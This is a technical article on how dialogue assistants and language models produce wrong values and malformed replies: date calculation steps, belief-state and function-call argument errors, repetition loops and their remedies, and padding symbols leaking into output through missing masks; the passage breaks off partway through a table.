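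Suppose that on Monday 27 October 2025 a driver in Palo Alto says, "Remind me about football next Thursday at 3 with Marie", and means the Thursday of the following week. The assistant can go wrong at seven points before it has stored the reminder:

| Step | Correct result | Possible mistake | Reminder after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate the values | day "next Thursday", time "3", guest Marie | takes "3" as a day of the month | 3 November |
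| 2. Find today's date | Monday 27 October 2025 | assumes 2023, when 27 October was a Friday | 2 November |
| 3. Interpret "next" | Thursday of next week | takes the nearest Thursday | 30 October |
| 4. Count ten days forward | 27 + 10 − 31 = 6 November | gives October 30 days | 7 November |
| 5. Complete the time | 15:00 | reads "3" as 03:00 | 3 in the morning |
| 6. Write the date | 06/11/2025, day first | calendar program reads the month first | 11 June |
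| 7. Add the offset from universal time | −08:00 | uses −07:00, the offset on 27 October | 2pm |

The last mistake is possible because clocks in California went back an hour on 2 November, between the request and the reminder. Checking that the reminder is set for the future would catch 11 June, but not 30 October or 7 November. If each of the seven steps succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, the assistant would get them all right 81% of the time.

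Language models have no clock, so the second step depends on what their prompt contains. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways of measuring which year a model treats as current when its prompt gives no date. The first is to ask the model for the current year. The second is to prompt it with "In 2019 there", and the same words with other years, to find the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" is more probable than "was" or "were". For models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of their training data.

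Stating a different year in the prompt changed the answer to the direct question in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%. An assistant therefore needs the date in its prompt and will usually repeat it correctly. The researchers did not test phrases such as "next Thursday", so we don't know whether the old year still implied by the verbs also affects calendar calculations.

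### How a wrong value reaches the booking

In the attention model, the date exists only as numbers until the reply appears. A developer who finds "the 15th" there can't easily tell whether the network misread the request or read it correctly and then wrote the wrong word. An explicit belief state separates the two. AuGPT first writes the belief state as text, such as "restaurant {day = sunday, time = 13:30}". A program queries the database with it, and AuGPT then writes a reply with placeholders, which the program fills from the query results and the belief state. With $c$ for the conversation, $b$ for the belief state and $r$ for the reply, Kulhánek and colleagues write this as

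$$p(r \mid c) = \sum_b p\big(r \mid \mathrm{Query}(b),\, b,\, c\big)\; p(b \mid c).$$

The formula weights every possible belief state by its probability, but the running system generates only one, using greedy decoding. If that state wrongly contains the 15th, the program searches for that date, books it and puts it in the confirmation, leaving the user's own sentence as the only evidence of the mistake.

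A developer can compare that sentence with the belief state at each turn. One user who had been looking for a theatre asked twice for a place to stay, but the belief state still contained only "attraction {type = theatre}", and AuGPT kept offering theatres. AuGPT added a hotel search once the user used the word "hotel".

Values can also carry over from one task to another. One user looked for a Sunday train for one person, then asked for a table at the restaurant Sitar Tandoori on "the same day, 13:30". AuGPT correctly recorded Sunday, but it also recorded a party of one and booked the table without asking. Kulhánek and colleagues think the most probable cause is the training data, because most of its dialogues carry such information over.

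On one version of the MultiWOZ data, AuGPT got 97.2% of individual slots right but only 56.5% of whole belief states. The two figures are compatible because 20 independent slots with that accuracy would all be right 57% of the time. Replacing AuGPT's belief states with correct ones did not change how closely its wording matched the human replies, since a sentence with a placeholder for the day is the same whichever day the program later inserts.

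### Which errors make a conversation fail

Expert annotators held 130 conversations with AuGPT, following goals from the MultiWOZ test set, and traced each error to a component. They found at least one error in 50 conversations, but only 17 of the 130 failed, a success rate of 86.9%.

| Source of the error | Conversations with such an error | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Belief state | 30 | 10 |
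| Policy (what to reply) | 21 | 2 |
| Database | 4 | 3 |
| Other | 6 | 2 |

A third of the conversations with a belief-state error failed, compared with a tenth of those with a policy error. The numbers are small, so chance may account for some of the gap. Belief-state errors also include more than misread values, such as ignoring what the user has said and staying with theatres when the user wants a hotel. The annotators counted bookings made without all the necessary information, like the table for one, as policy errors. Kulhánek and colleagues add that their annotators probably worked harder than ordinary users to rescue a conversation. In a separate evaluation, crowd workers judged 82.6% of their conversations successful.

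Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems*, isolated the effect of wrong values by deliberately inserting errors. They simulated users who wanted cinema tickets, such as two seats for *Zoolander 2* in Seattle at 9:25 the next evening. An error generator altered the record of what the user had said before it reached the booking agent, a network that learned by trial and error what to do next. A conversation succeeded only if the agent booked a ticket that met all the user's conditions.

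Li and colleagues compared three kinds of slot error, each at a rate of 10%, in which the generator deleted a slot, changed only its value, or changed both the slot and its value. Changing only the value did the most harm, and the other two had similar, smaller effects. They report only learning curves averaged over ten runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In their explanation, the agent has difficulty noticing a wrong value and goes on to book the wrong ticket. An agent that has the wrong date has no reason to ask for it, as it could if the date were missing. Changing the slot as well as the value may have done less harm because it leaves the original slot empty.

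The trained agent succeeded in 90% of conversations when there were no errors, 79% when 10% of both the slots and the user's apparent intentions contained errors, and 76% when 20% did. An agent with hand-written rules succeeded in 41%, 21% and 12%. According to Li and colleagues, trained agents can learn to confirm values with the user, though this makes conversations slightly longer. Confirmation suits this kind of error particularly well because the user knows the right answer. For example, the driver who wanted football on the 11th can correct the system if it says the 15th, but a driver who is told that Palo Alto Cafe is 6 miles away can't correct the distance.

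### Users who correct themselves

People also change a value mid-sentence, as in "a reservation for six, I mean, for eight". A system that copies the wrong number is still repeating something the user said.

In *Analysing the potential of seq-to-seq models for incremental interpretation*, Hupkes, Bouwmeester and Fernández (2018) tested a Seq2Seq model with attention on simulated bAbI restaurant dialogues. They used the original dialogues and bAbI+, a version to which other researchers had added hesitations, restarts and self-corrections. At the end of each dialogue, the model had to write a database request with the cuisine, city, party size and price range.

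| Training dialogues | Test dialogues | Requests entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 100% |
| Original | bAbI+ | 50.4% |
| bAbI+ | bAbI+ | 98.7% |
| bAbI+ | Original | 99.2% |

The model trained on the original dialogues handled hesitations and restarts almost perfectly, so self-corrections caused nearly all of its wrong requests. In one dialogue, the user asked for a table "for six oh no eight", repeated the number eight, and then changed "a moderate price range" to "a cheap price range". The model requested a cheap restaurant for six people, missing the first correction but following the second. Hupkes and colleagues found no consistent pattern in its choices.

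Only half of the requests were entirely correct, but 90.1% of the words across all requests were correct. If a request counts as five words (the command and four values), these figures mean that almost every faulty request had exactly one wrong value. Such a request is complete and well formed, and the database will answer it.

Training on self-corrections solved the problem in this dataset, but the network did not seem to learn how a correction is built. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect from the encoder's vectors whether the current word belonged to a correction. When the classifiers flagged a word as the corrected value, they were right only 21.3% of the time. The network didn't depend much on phrases such as "oh no" or "sorry". Every correction in its training data had one, yet its accuracy was 97% on test dialogues without them. This matters because only 18.5% of self-corrections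 in a collection of recorded telephone calls contained such a phrase.

In corrections like those in bAbI+, the later value replaces the earlier one, so a network could do well by always taking the last value mentioned. Such a network would fail on "the 11th, not the 15th", where the correct value comes first. Hupkes and colleagues did not test corrections in that order.

### Dates in language models

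Current language models read text as tokens, which are pieces of words or numbers, and the pieces often cut across the parts of a date. In Bhatia and colleagues' example, a tokeniser splits 20250312, for 12 March 2025, into 202, 503 and 12. The middle token joins the last digit of the year to the month. They measure the damage with a fragmentation ratio,

$$F = 0.10\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{split}} + 0.10\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{delimiter}} + 0.05\,(N - N_b) + 0.30\,\theta.$$

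The first two terms apply if the tokeniser splits a year, month or day, or loses a separator such as a slash. $N$ is the number of tokens, $N_b$ is the number in an ideal split, and $\theta$ measures how much the two sets of tokens differ. GPT-4o splits 10271606, which stands for 27 October 1606, into 102, 716 and 06. Three is the ideal number of tokens, but none is the whole year, month or day, so $\theta$ is 1 and $F = 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40$.

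The smaller GPT-4o-mini answered 71.2% of questions correctly when the dates were written as DD/MM/YYYY, and 61.2% without the slashes. Accuracy was also lower for historical and future dates, which tokenisers split more. The second comparison is weaker evidence, because questions such as which team a footballer played for on a given day also test what the model knows about the period.

A later study of 20 models in five languages, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026), found that the effect of tokenisation depends on the language. Splitting dates into pieces predicted errors best in languages with little training data, such as Hausa, where one tokeniser breaks the month "Oktoba" into three. In languages with plenty of data, models often coped even with dates split into single digits. Accuracy in these languages depended more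 on whether the model's internal vectors arranged the years in order along a line. Tokenisation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of a wrong date for someone using an English calendar.

These models are worse at calculating dates than at recognizing them. *Date Fragments* tested ten models that had up to 14 billion parameters or were of undisclosed size. They were 88% to 97% accurate at judging whether two dates written differently were the same, but scored between 24% and 65% on date arithmetic. Some of the arithmetic questions involved thousands of days, though, which requests for reminders rarely do.

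*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests models on irregular parts of the calendar, such as clock changes, time zones and week numbering. On 500 realistic questions, GPT-5-nano gave exactly the right answer 73.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored between 10.2% and 28.0%. One of these, Phi-4, wrote its answer in a valid format only 54.0% of the time. After the researchers added the format and calendar rules to the prompt, all of its answers were in a valid format, but only 45.0% were correct. These are small or inexpensive models, and the questions are deliberately difficult, so the scores do not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

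### Wrong values in function calls

Many assistants now pass the user's request to other software through function calls. The model writes the name of a function, such as one that creates a calendar event, and fills in its arguments. These arguments serve the same purpose as the slots and values of a belief state, and a wrong argument spreads in the same way.

In *PluginEval*, Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026) tested five large models on 2,500 Chinese requests that needed a function call. Another model, GPT-5.2, compared the calls with verified ones and classified the errors. Human reviewers checked a sample of the argument errors it reported and confirmed between 88% and 93% of them. The last column of the table leaves out requests for which the tested model failed to call a required function.

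| Model | Wrong date or time | Missing argument | Other wrong value | Wrong date or time, if all functions called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4% | 3.7% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.5% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.4% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 13.7% |

Dates and times account for about half of all argument errors in every model. GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate in the first column only because it failed to call a required function in a third of the requests, and so had fewer chances to get a date wrong. The rates also depend on how difficult the requests are. Date and time errors fell to between 4% and 5% when Xu and colleagues raised the share of easy requests from 40% to 60%. The scoring is also strict, counting a range of days as wrong if the user wanted a single day.

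Wrong values are common outside calendars too. In *BioTool* (2026), a test of calls to biomedical databases, wrong values affected 8.2% of cases for Claude 4.5, 10.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28.9% for GPT-5.1. The three models left out a required argument in only 5% to 6% of cases. In one typical mistake, a model chose a search program that compares proteins with proteins when the request needed one that compares proteins with translated DNA. *Agent Seer* (2026) counted 223 calls in which a wrong value was the main fault in the arguments, compared with 31 for a value of the wrong type and 11 for a wrong argument name. Software can check names and types automatically, but these checks can't catch 30 October in place of 6 November because both are valid dates.

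In tasks that require several calls in a row, a model can also fill in a value too early. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) found that the most common failure was using a value that neither the initial input nor an earlier call had supplied. AuGPT made a similar mistake when it booked a table for one before the user had given the number of people.

Some apparent errors are only differences in wording. *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* (2025) examined calls that had the right function but arguments that did not match the expected ones. Of these mismatches, 50.2% were paraphrases of the expected value and only 6.8% were wrong values. An exact-match score would therefore greatly overstate how often these models misread a request.

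## Repeated words and loops

Nobody needs a database to see that "he is is is away at" has gone wrong. Plain Seq2Seq gave this reply to the driver who wanted the grocery store without heavy traffic. Madotto and colleagues print four models' replies to 11 driver turns. In ten of these 44 replies (counting three versions of Mem2Seq as one), a word or phrase directly follows itself:

| Model | Replies with a repeat, of 11 | What repeats |
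|---|---|---|
| Plain Seq2Seq | 3 | "at at"; "from from"; "is is is" |
| Seq2Seq with attention | 2 | "away away"; "for durham for durham" |
| Ptr-Unk | 4 | "away away"; "is is is"; "reminder reminder football activity football activity"; "in in the to to the the the" |
| Mem2Seq | 1 | "you you" |

These are chosen examples, so the counts are not error rates. Most of the repeated words are short and common, and the main exceptions ("reminder", "football activity" and "Durham") are words the driver had just said.

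### A decoder that remembers one word

Suppose the next word depended only on the one before it. Greedy decoding would then give every word $w$ a single fixed successor $f(w)$, and the reply would be $w, f(w), f(f(w))$ and so on. The In-Car vocabulary has 1,601 entries, so unless the decoder reaches the symbol that ends a reply, some word must repeat within 1,601 steps. Because that word has the same successor as before, and so does each word after it, the reply would then loop forever.

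A decoder can loop even when each individual prediction is reasonable. If "the" leads to "address", "address" to "is", "is" to "at" and "at" to "the", the decoder writes "the address is at the address is at" forever, although each pair of words is ordinary English.

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, turned this toy model into a measure of repetition. Let $B$ be the table of probabilities that one word follows another, leaving out the end symbol, and let $m$ be the average number of words that can follow a given word. Their measure is

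$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^{2k})}{m^k}.$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up the probabilities that each word leads back to itself after $2k$ steps. Under greedy decoding $m = 1$, so the divisor never grows. The four-word loop above contributes 0, 4, 0, 4 and so on, which makes $R$ infinite. When words have several possible successors, the terms shrink and the sum can be finite.

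Fu and colleagues attribute repetition to words with high inflow, which many other words are likely to lead to. In navigation replies, "away" would be one, since it can follow every distance. But high inflow is hard to separate from high frequency. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) found that in 12 of 13 language models, repetition led to at least one word in the top tenth for inflow. Comparison with the 50 words closest in frequency showed that the apparent preference for high inflow was an effect of frequency.

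### What a longer memory changes

The toy model couldn't have generated "he is is is away at". If "is" were the most probable word after "is", the decoder would never have reached "away". Plain Seq2Seq stopped repeating "is" because its choice of word also depends on a recurrent state, which changes even when the last word doesn't.

Treating that state as a single number shows how a network can stop repeating a word or get stuck on it. Suppose the state is 1 when the network first writes "is", and each further "is" moves it halfway towards 2, giving 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. If "is" stays the most probable word only while the state is below 1.8, the network writes it three times and moves on. If "is" stays the most probable word all the way up to 2, the network writes it forever, because the state never gets past 2. A real state has hundreds of numbers, but it can settle in the same way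 when the input stops changing.

A transformer's context grows by a word at every step, so the model never receives exactly the same input twice and the counting argument no longer guarantees a loop. Fu and colleagues proved that repetition stays close to the toy model's level if each step's probabilities differ from a fixed table only by small, independent random amounts. Experiments with language models cast doubt on this assumption, because when a phrase repeats, the probabilities shift in one direction, towards repeating it again.

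### Attention that returns to the same place

A network that uses copying or attention can repeat a word because it reads the same part of the input twice. This probably explains why Ptr-Unk produced "reminder reminder football activity football activity for this this", since every word in that output occurs in the driver's request.

The best evidence for this cause comes from summarization. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, trained a network that could copy words from news articles. It got nearly all the facts right but still repeated itself often. They then gave it a running total of where its attention had been, called the coverage vector, and added a penalty for going back:

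$$c_{ti} = \sum_{s<t} a_{si}, \qquad \text{penalty}_t = \lambda \sum_i \min(a_{ti},\, c_{ti}).$$

Here $a_{ti}$ is the attention on input position $i$ at step $t$, and $c_{ti}$ is the total attention that position has already received. Training minimizes the usual loss plus the penalty. Suppose an input has two positions, and the first step puts 90% of the attention on "reminder" and 10% on "football". Repeating these weights at the next step gives a penalty of $0.9 + 0.1 = 1$, before multiplying by $\lambda$. Reversing them instead gives $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$.

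After 3,000 more training steps, about 1% of the total, the summaries had roughly as few duplicated phrases as the human ones. A score for word overlap with the human summaries rose from 36.4 to 39.5. Giving the network the coverage vector without the penalty had no discernible effect on repetition. The change acted on attention and nearly eliminated the repeats, so attention returning to the same positions must have been a major cause in that network. GLMP's rule against copying twice from one memory position is a stricter version of the same idea.

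Coverage has less to offer against "is is is" when "is" comes from the vocabulary and not from any place in the input.

### Probability that rises with each repeat

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that a phrase becomes more probable each time GPT-2 repeats it. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including random ones.

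Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They fed a transformer 3,000 sentences, a third of them strings of random tokens, repeating each one 100 times in a row. On the second occurrence, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been on the first. The average probability kept rising and then levelled off. It rose faster and higher for sentences that were probable to begin with, which makes loops a particular problem for greedy decoding because it writes such sentences.

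Repetition can make a word much more likely to appear again. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. A single shared token was enough to start this effect.

Suppose a phrase has a 20% chance of recurring and each recurrence doubles the odds. The chance then rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%. If it levels off at a probability $p$, a decoder that samples words will repeat the phrase another $p/(1-p)$ times on average before it produces something else. That is 4 times at 80% and 99 times at 99%. At either probability, a greedy decoder will keep repeating the phrase indefinitely because it always picks the most likely word.

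A model can often predict text well by copying what followed the same words earlier, and *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reviews evidence that models learn this as a general skill. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace repetitive output to the training data. They found that repetition in the data correlated strongly with repetition in the output, and that blocking some of the attention to repeated words during training greatly reduced repetition in the output. They argue that other remedies work because those remedies also penalize repetitions in the data.

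Repeating a word mainly makes it more likely to be the very next word. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) found that a word's probability immediately after a run of copies rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20. One clause later, in all 13 models tested, the word's probability rose at first but had fallen back once there were 30 copies.

These experiments explain how a loop can last for pages, but they explain the In-Car stutters less well. Reinforcement should have made a fourth "is" more likely than the third, yet plain Seq2Seq produced "away" instead.

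### A gap where the entity should be

In "We're 2 miles away from from and there is a road block nearby", the second "from" appears where the name of a tea house should be. "The is at at" is missing a name and an address, and "he is is is away at" is missing a place and a distance.

A result about reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, shows why a common word might fill such a gap. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, consider a network that has to choose between one easy option and $n$ hard ones. In the training data, the right hard option follows with probability $1-p$ and the easy one with probability $p$. If the network can't tell the hard options apart, and all are equally common, training leads it to

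$$P(\text{easy}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each hard option}) = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

Greedy decoding therefore takes the easy option whenever $n > (1-p)/p$.

In the tea house example, suppose people follow "away from" with a place name 90% of the time and with one particular common word the other 10%. A network that can't tell which of 30 places is right gives each place a probability of 3% and the common word 10%, so greedy decoding writes the common word, although people rarely did. If the choice were instead among only five distances, each would get 18%, and the network would write a distance, though possibly the wrong one.

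A model that can't read the KB can thus give a confident wrong value when there are few candidates and repeat words when there are many. The tea-house reply fits this account, since it gives a distance and a traffic report, which have few possible values, but no name. The nearest tea house was 4 miles away, and no place in the KB had a road block. None of plain Seq2Seq's six printed navigation replies names a place. But only one of them gives a distance, so the number of candidates can't be the whole explanation.

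The decoder repeats the common word because that word doesn't supply the missing name. After "from from", the sentence still needs a name, and the decoder still can't select one. Eventually the decoder's state moves on to the next part of the reply.

Pipis and colleagues tested the mechanism on small transformers that learned to walk through a graph from a root with five branches. The training walks took the correct branch 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. A network that can't identify the correct branch assigns each one a probability of about 14%, so going back, at 30%, is the most probable move. At low temperature, where decoding is nearly greedy, the networks kept going back, while a perfect learner never would.

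If missing facts cause repetition, supplying the facts should reduce it. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) came close to testing this in dialogue with Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one speaker can look things up. They compared a generator that received sentences from Wikipedia with one that had only the conversation. They read a sample of 20 conversations from each system without knowing which system had produced them. The generator without Wikipedia sentences often repeated itself, as in "cookies are made of flour, oil, oil, and oil", while the one with them repeated itself much less.

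This supports the third cause, but they give no counts, and they offer another reason for the improvement: the generator with knowledge tended to copy long fragments of Wikipedia, and human-written text rarely repeats words. The generator still repeated itself in a conversation about dairy farming, where it told its partner in two consecutive replies that the iPhone first came out in 2007.

The In-Car replies are consistent with this. Mem2Seq's only doubled word, "you you", is in the gas-station reply that lacks both a name and a distance.

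### Choosing words at random

Sampling picks the next word at random according to the probabilities, so one word being slightly more likely than the others no longer guarantees a loop. The temperature, $\tau$, controls how much the scores matter by replacing each $e^{o_w}$ in the softmax with $e^{o_w/\tau}$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Sampling from the whole vocabulary allows many unsuitable words, so Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of words whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95.

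For each method, GPT-2 Large generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. A passage counted as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Method | Passages stuck in a loop |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidate texts | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the top 40 words, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Sampling from the top 40 words | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 0.36% |
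| Sampling from all words | 0.22% |
| Human text | 0.28% |

The passages were open-ended continuations of web pages. Holtzman and colleagues expect fewer loops in tasks where the input largely determines the output, and they place task-oriented dialogue between these two kinds of task.

In a dialogue system, random choice affects facts as well as wording. In the earlier sharp case, the café's correct distance had 93.0% of the probability and The Westin's distance had 4.6%. Greedy decoding always gives the correct distance, but nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps both and gives the wrong one 4.7% of the time.

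In AuGPT, Kulhánek and colleagues avoid most of the errors that sampling can cause. They use greedy decoding for the belief state, where a random choice could make the system book the wrong day, and nucleus sampling only for the reply, which has placeholders where the facts will go.

### Penalizing repeated words

A repetition penalty lowers the score of words that the reply already contains. In a simple version,

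$$o'_w = o_w - \beta\, n_w,$$

where $n_w$ is how often the word has occurred and $\beta$ sets the strength. Blocking is harsher and forbids the decoder from writing any sequence of, say, four words twice. Both methods act on a finished model, which will go on assigning high probabilities to repeats.

Unlikelihood training changes the probabilities themselves. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a term to the usual loss:

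$$\mathcal{L}^t = -\alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}^t} \log\big(1 - P(c)\big) - \log P(x_t).$$

The set $\mathcal{C}^t$ contains all the words so far except $x_t$, the correct next word. With $\alpha = 1$, giving an unwanted repeat a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and giving it 90% adds 2.30.

This version trains only on human text, in which loops hardly ever occur, so the network gets no practice in leaving one. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a second stage. The network writes its own continuations, and the loss penalizes every word that belongs to a repeated sequence. They measured the share of four-word sequences in each greedy continuation that duplicated another:

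| Training | Duplicated four-word sequences |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% |
| Unlikelihood on human text | 28.3% |
| Unlikelihood on the network's own text | 13.7% |
| Both | 5.8% |
| Human text | 0.6% |

The second stage took only 1,500 updates. The network became slightly worse at predicting human text (its perplexity rose from 25.6 to 26.7), but crowd workers preferred its continuations to the ordinary network's in 82% of comparisons.

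Kulhánek and colleagues applied the first version of unlikelihood training to task-oriented dialogue, where its benefit is hard to detect. In 1,000 conversations with a simulated user, their system, AuGPT, succeeded in 60.1% with the method and 59.3% without it, a gap that chance could easily produce. Among conversations that called for a booking, it booked the correct entity in 85.7% with the method and 90.8% without. This difference reversed, to 85.6% with the method and 81.3% without, when they trained on all the data instead of only the dialogues with consistent labels. None of these scores counts repeated words. AuGPT also samples its replies, which would already have prevented many loops.

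### When a reply needs the same time twice

One of the printed In-Car calendars has a yoga session and a doctor's appointment on Wednesday at 2pm. If the driver asks about both, a correct reply is "Yoga is on Wednesday at 2pm and the doctor's appointment is on Wednesday at 2pm."

Suppose the decoder has reached the last word and "2pm" leads "1pm" by 0.8 points. A penalty of $\beta = 1$ for repeating "2pm" puts "1pm" ahead, and the driver hears the time of the conference. If the lead had been 3 points, "2pm" would have stayed ahead. The penalty is most dangerous when the network's top scores are already close, and it can replace a harmless repetition with a value from the wrong row.

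Blocking repeated four-word sequences is worse here because "on Wednesday at 2pm" has four words. When two events share that time, the decoder has to write some other time for the second, however high a probability it gave 2pm. A person could write "both are on Wednesday at 2pm", but a greedy decoder that has already written "on Wednesday at" can't go back.

Unlikelihood training on human replies does less damage. It never penalizes the second "2pm" where the human wrote it. It lowers the probability of "2pm" at the eight words in between, but the penalty there is almost zero if the network already gives a time almost no probability. The second stage has no such exemption, so it penalizes the network even when the sentence is correct.

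Coverage penalizes a network for returning to the same position, rather than for repeating a word. The two times are in separate cells of the calendar, so the network can copy both without penalty. Coverage would only be a disadvantage if the network had to use the same cell twice, for example to name a shop and then offer directions to it by name.

Xu, Liu and colleagues point out that names and set phrases must often recur in a text, and they designed their remedy, DITTO, to allow for this. DITTO trains the network on artificial examples in which a whole sentence repeats, teaching it to multiply each token's probability by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 with each repetition. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a token at 40% should fall to 20% and then 10%. The network also continues to train on normal text, so it can still learn when a name should recur. DITTO reduced repetition without making the network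 worse at predicting text, but it targets whole sentences, not stutters such as "from from".

Legitimate repeats are common in AuGPT's belief states. If a user wants a train and a restaurant table on the same Sunday, the belief state must include "day = sunday" twice. Kulhánek and colleagues apply the unlikelihood loss only to replies, so it doesn't discourage the second entry.

### Loops in current models

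Better training data and larger models had made looping less severe by the time reasoning models appeared, but it has returned in open reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions, the kind that most resembles a dialogue assistant.

Pipis and colleagues tested language models on problems from a US high-school mathematics contest and counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of its answers, and a related 32-billion-parameter model looped in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30%, while the larger model it learned from looped in only 4%. If the student had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, the two rates would have been about the same, so the researchers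 attribute most of the gap to imperfect learning.

OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. In one case, it had to find a probability involving pairs of letters but kept restating how to form a pair. Its teacher, also using greedy decoding, made progress when it took over just before the final loop. A model that can't find the next useful step can always restate a known fact, just as the network in the tea-house example could always output "from".

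Raising the temperature, as most providers recommend, removes most of these loops. But the small models' answers remain much longer than the teacher's, because random sampling gets a model out of a loop without teaching it the step it lacked. These rates were measured on open models from 2025 working on hard mathematics, so they are weak evidence of how often the strongest assistants of late 2026 repeat themselves in a short reply about a café.

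Loops also occur in spoken dialogue, which is closer to the driver's situation. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that can listen and speak at the same time. The words they repeat most are short and common, such as "of", "then", "you", "yeah" and "okay". In one of the models, PersonaPlex, the word that later dominated the loop became more frequent before the loop began. When the researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, both models they tested used it over the next 20 seconds, and they used it more often when it had been inserted more times.

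## Padding symbols in the reply

When Ptr-Unk confirmed the football reminder, its reply began "Okay setting PAD reminder reminder", with the padding symbol in the middle of the sentence.

### Making sentences the same length

Networks train faster on several sentences at once than on one at a time. Programmers therefore arrange sentences in batches. A batch is a grid with one number per word, so all its rows must have the same length. Two requests of five and three words look like this:

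| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | find | me | a | tea | house |
| B | snow | in | Oakland | PAD | PAD |

The network does the same arithmetic on the last two cells as on the words unless the program stops it with a mask. The mask is a second grid with a 1 for every real word and a 0 for every padding symbol.

Padding can take up much of a batch. In *Does the ChatBot Tutorial have a bug in the masking code?*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user printed a batch of five sentences in which 13 of the 40 positions are padding. The share can be higher when the input includes a KB. The football request has 16 words and needs no table. If it shares a batch with a conversation whose table brings the length to 80, 64 of the 80 positions in its row are padding.

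### What a missing mask does

Attention and pointing both use a softmax with one entry for every input position, including the padding. With a mask, position $i$ with score $s_i$ and mask value $m_i$ gets the weight

$$p_i = \frac{m_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{s_j}}.$$

Libraries such as PyText have a ready-made function for this. Giving the padding a score of zero isn't enough, because $e^0$ is 1.

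Suppose a pointer should copy "Oakland" from request B. The invented scores below show one step at which the network has clearly found the word and another at which it hasn't.

| Position | Clear: score | Masked | Unmasked | Unclear: score | Masked | Unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 0.0 | 4.7% | 4.0% | 0.0 | 31.6% | 15.5% |
| in | −1.0 | 1.7% | 1.5% | −0.2 | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Oakland | 3.0 | 93.6% | 81.2% | 0.3 | 42.6% | 20.9% |
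| PAD | 0.5 | 0% | 6.7% | 0.5 | 0% | 25.5% |
| PAD | 0.5 | 0% | 6.7% | 0.5 | 0% | 25.5% |

With the mask, the pointer copies "Oakland" in both the clear and the unclear case. Removing the mask changes only the unclear case, where the pointer copies PAD instead.

Attention is more sensitive to the amount of padding because it blends all the positions. In the football request, suppose the right word scores 4 and everything else in the row, including the 64 padding symbols, scores 0. Without a mask, the padding gets 48% of the weight and the right word 41%. A pointer that selects a single position would still copy the right word. But some copying networks use what Wu calls a soft gate, which merges the pointer's distribution with the vocabulary's. If such a network adds up the probabilities of identical words, PAD could have the highest probability here too.

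The training loss needs its own mask, because programmers pad the replies as well. *How to debug when GRU decoder predicts repeated words at inference*, another PyTorch thread, gives the example of the translation "ich heisse alice" followed by an end symbol and four padding symbols. Without a mask, half of the eight positions train the network to write padding. A network could get all three words and the end symbol wrong and still score 50% accuracy.

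In *Does opennmt-py use loss masking?*, a user of the translation software OpenNMT reports a similar problem. Training accuracy reached about 90% after a few hundred steps, but the translations were very poor. In a separate program, the user could reproduce this only by turning off the loss mask. If four fifths of the positions were padding, for example, a network that got all of the padding and half of the real characters right would score 90%.

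Programmers can avoid padding by batching only sequences of equal length, as a participant in the thread with the German example does. This is harder when each conversation has its own table.

### Ten padding symbols in eleven replies

Madotto and colleagues print 11 replies from Ptr-Unk. Eight contain PAD, and two of those contain it twice, which makes ten occurrences. None of the printed replies from the other models contains it. Comparing each reply with the human one, or with ordinary grammar, usually shows what should have been there:

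| Ptr-Unk's reply | What belongs there | Where the network could have copied it |
|---|---|---|
| "and PAD is no traffic" | there | nowhere |
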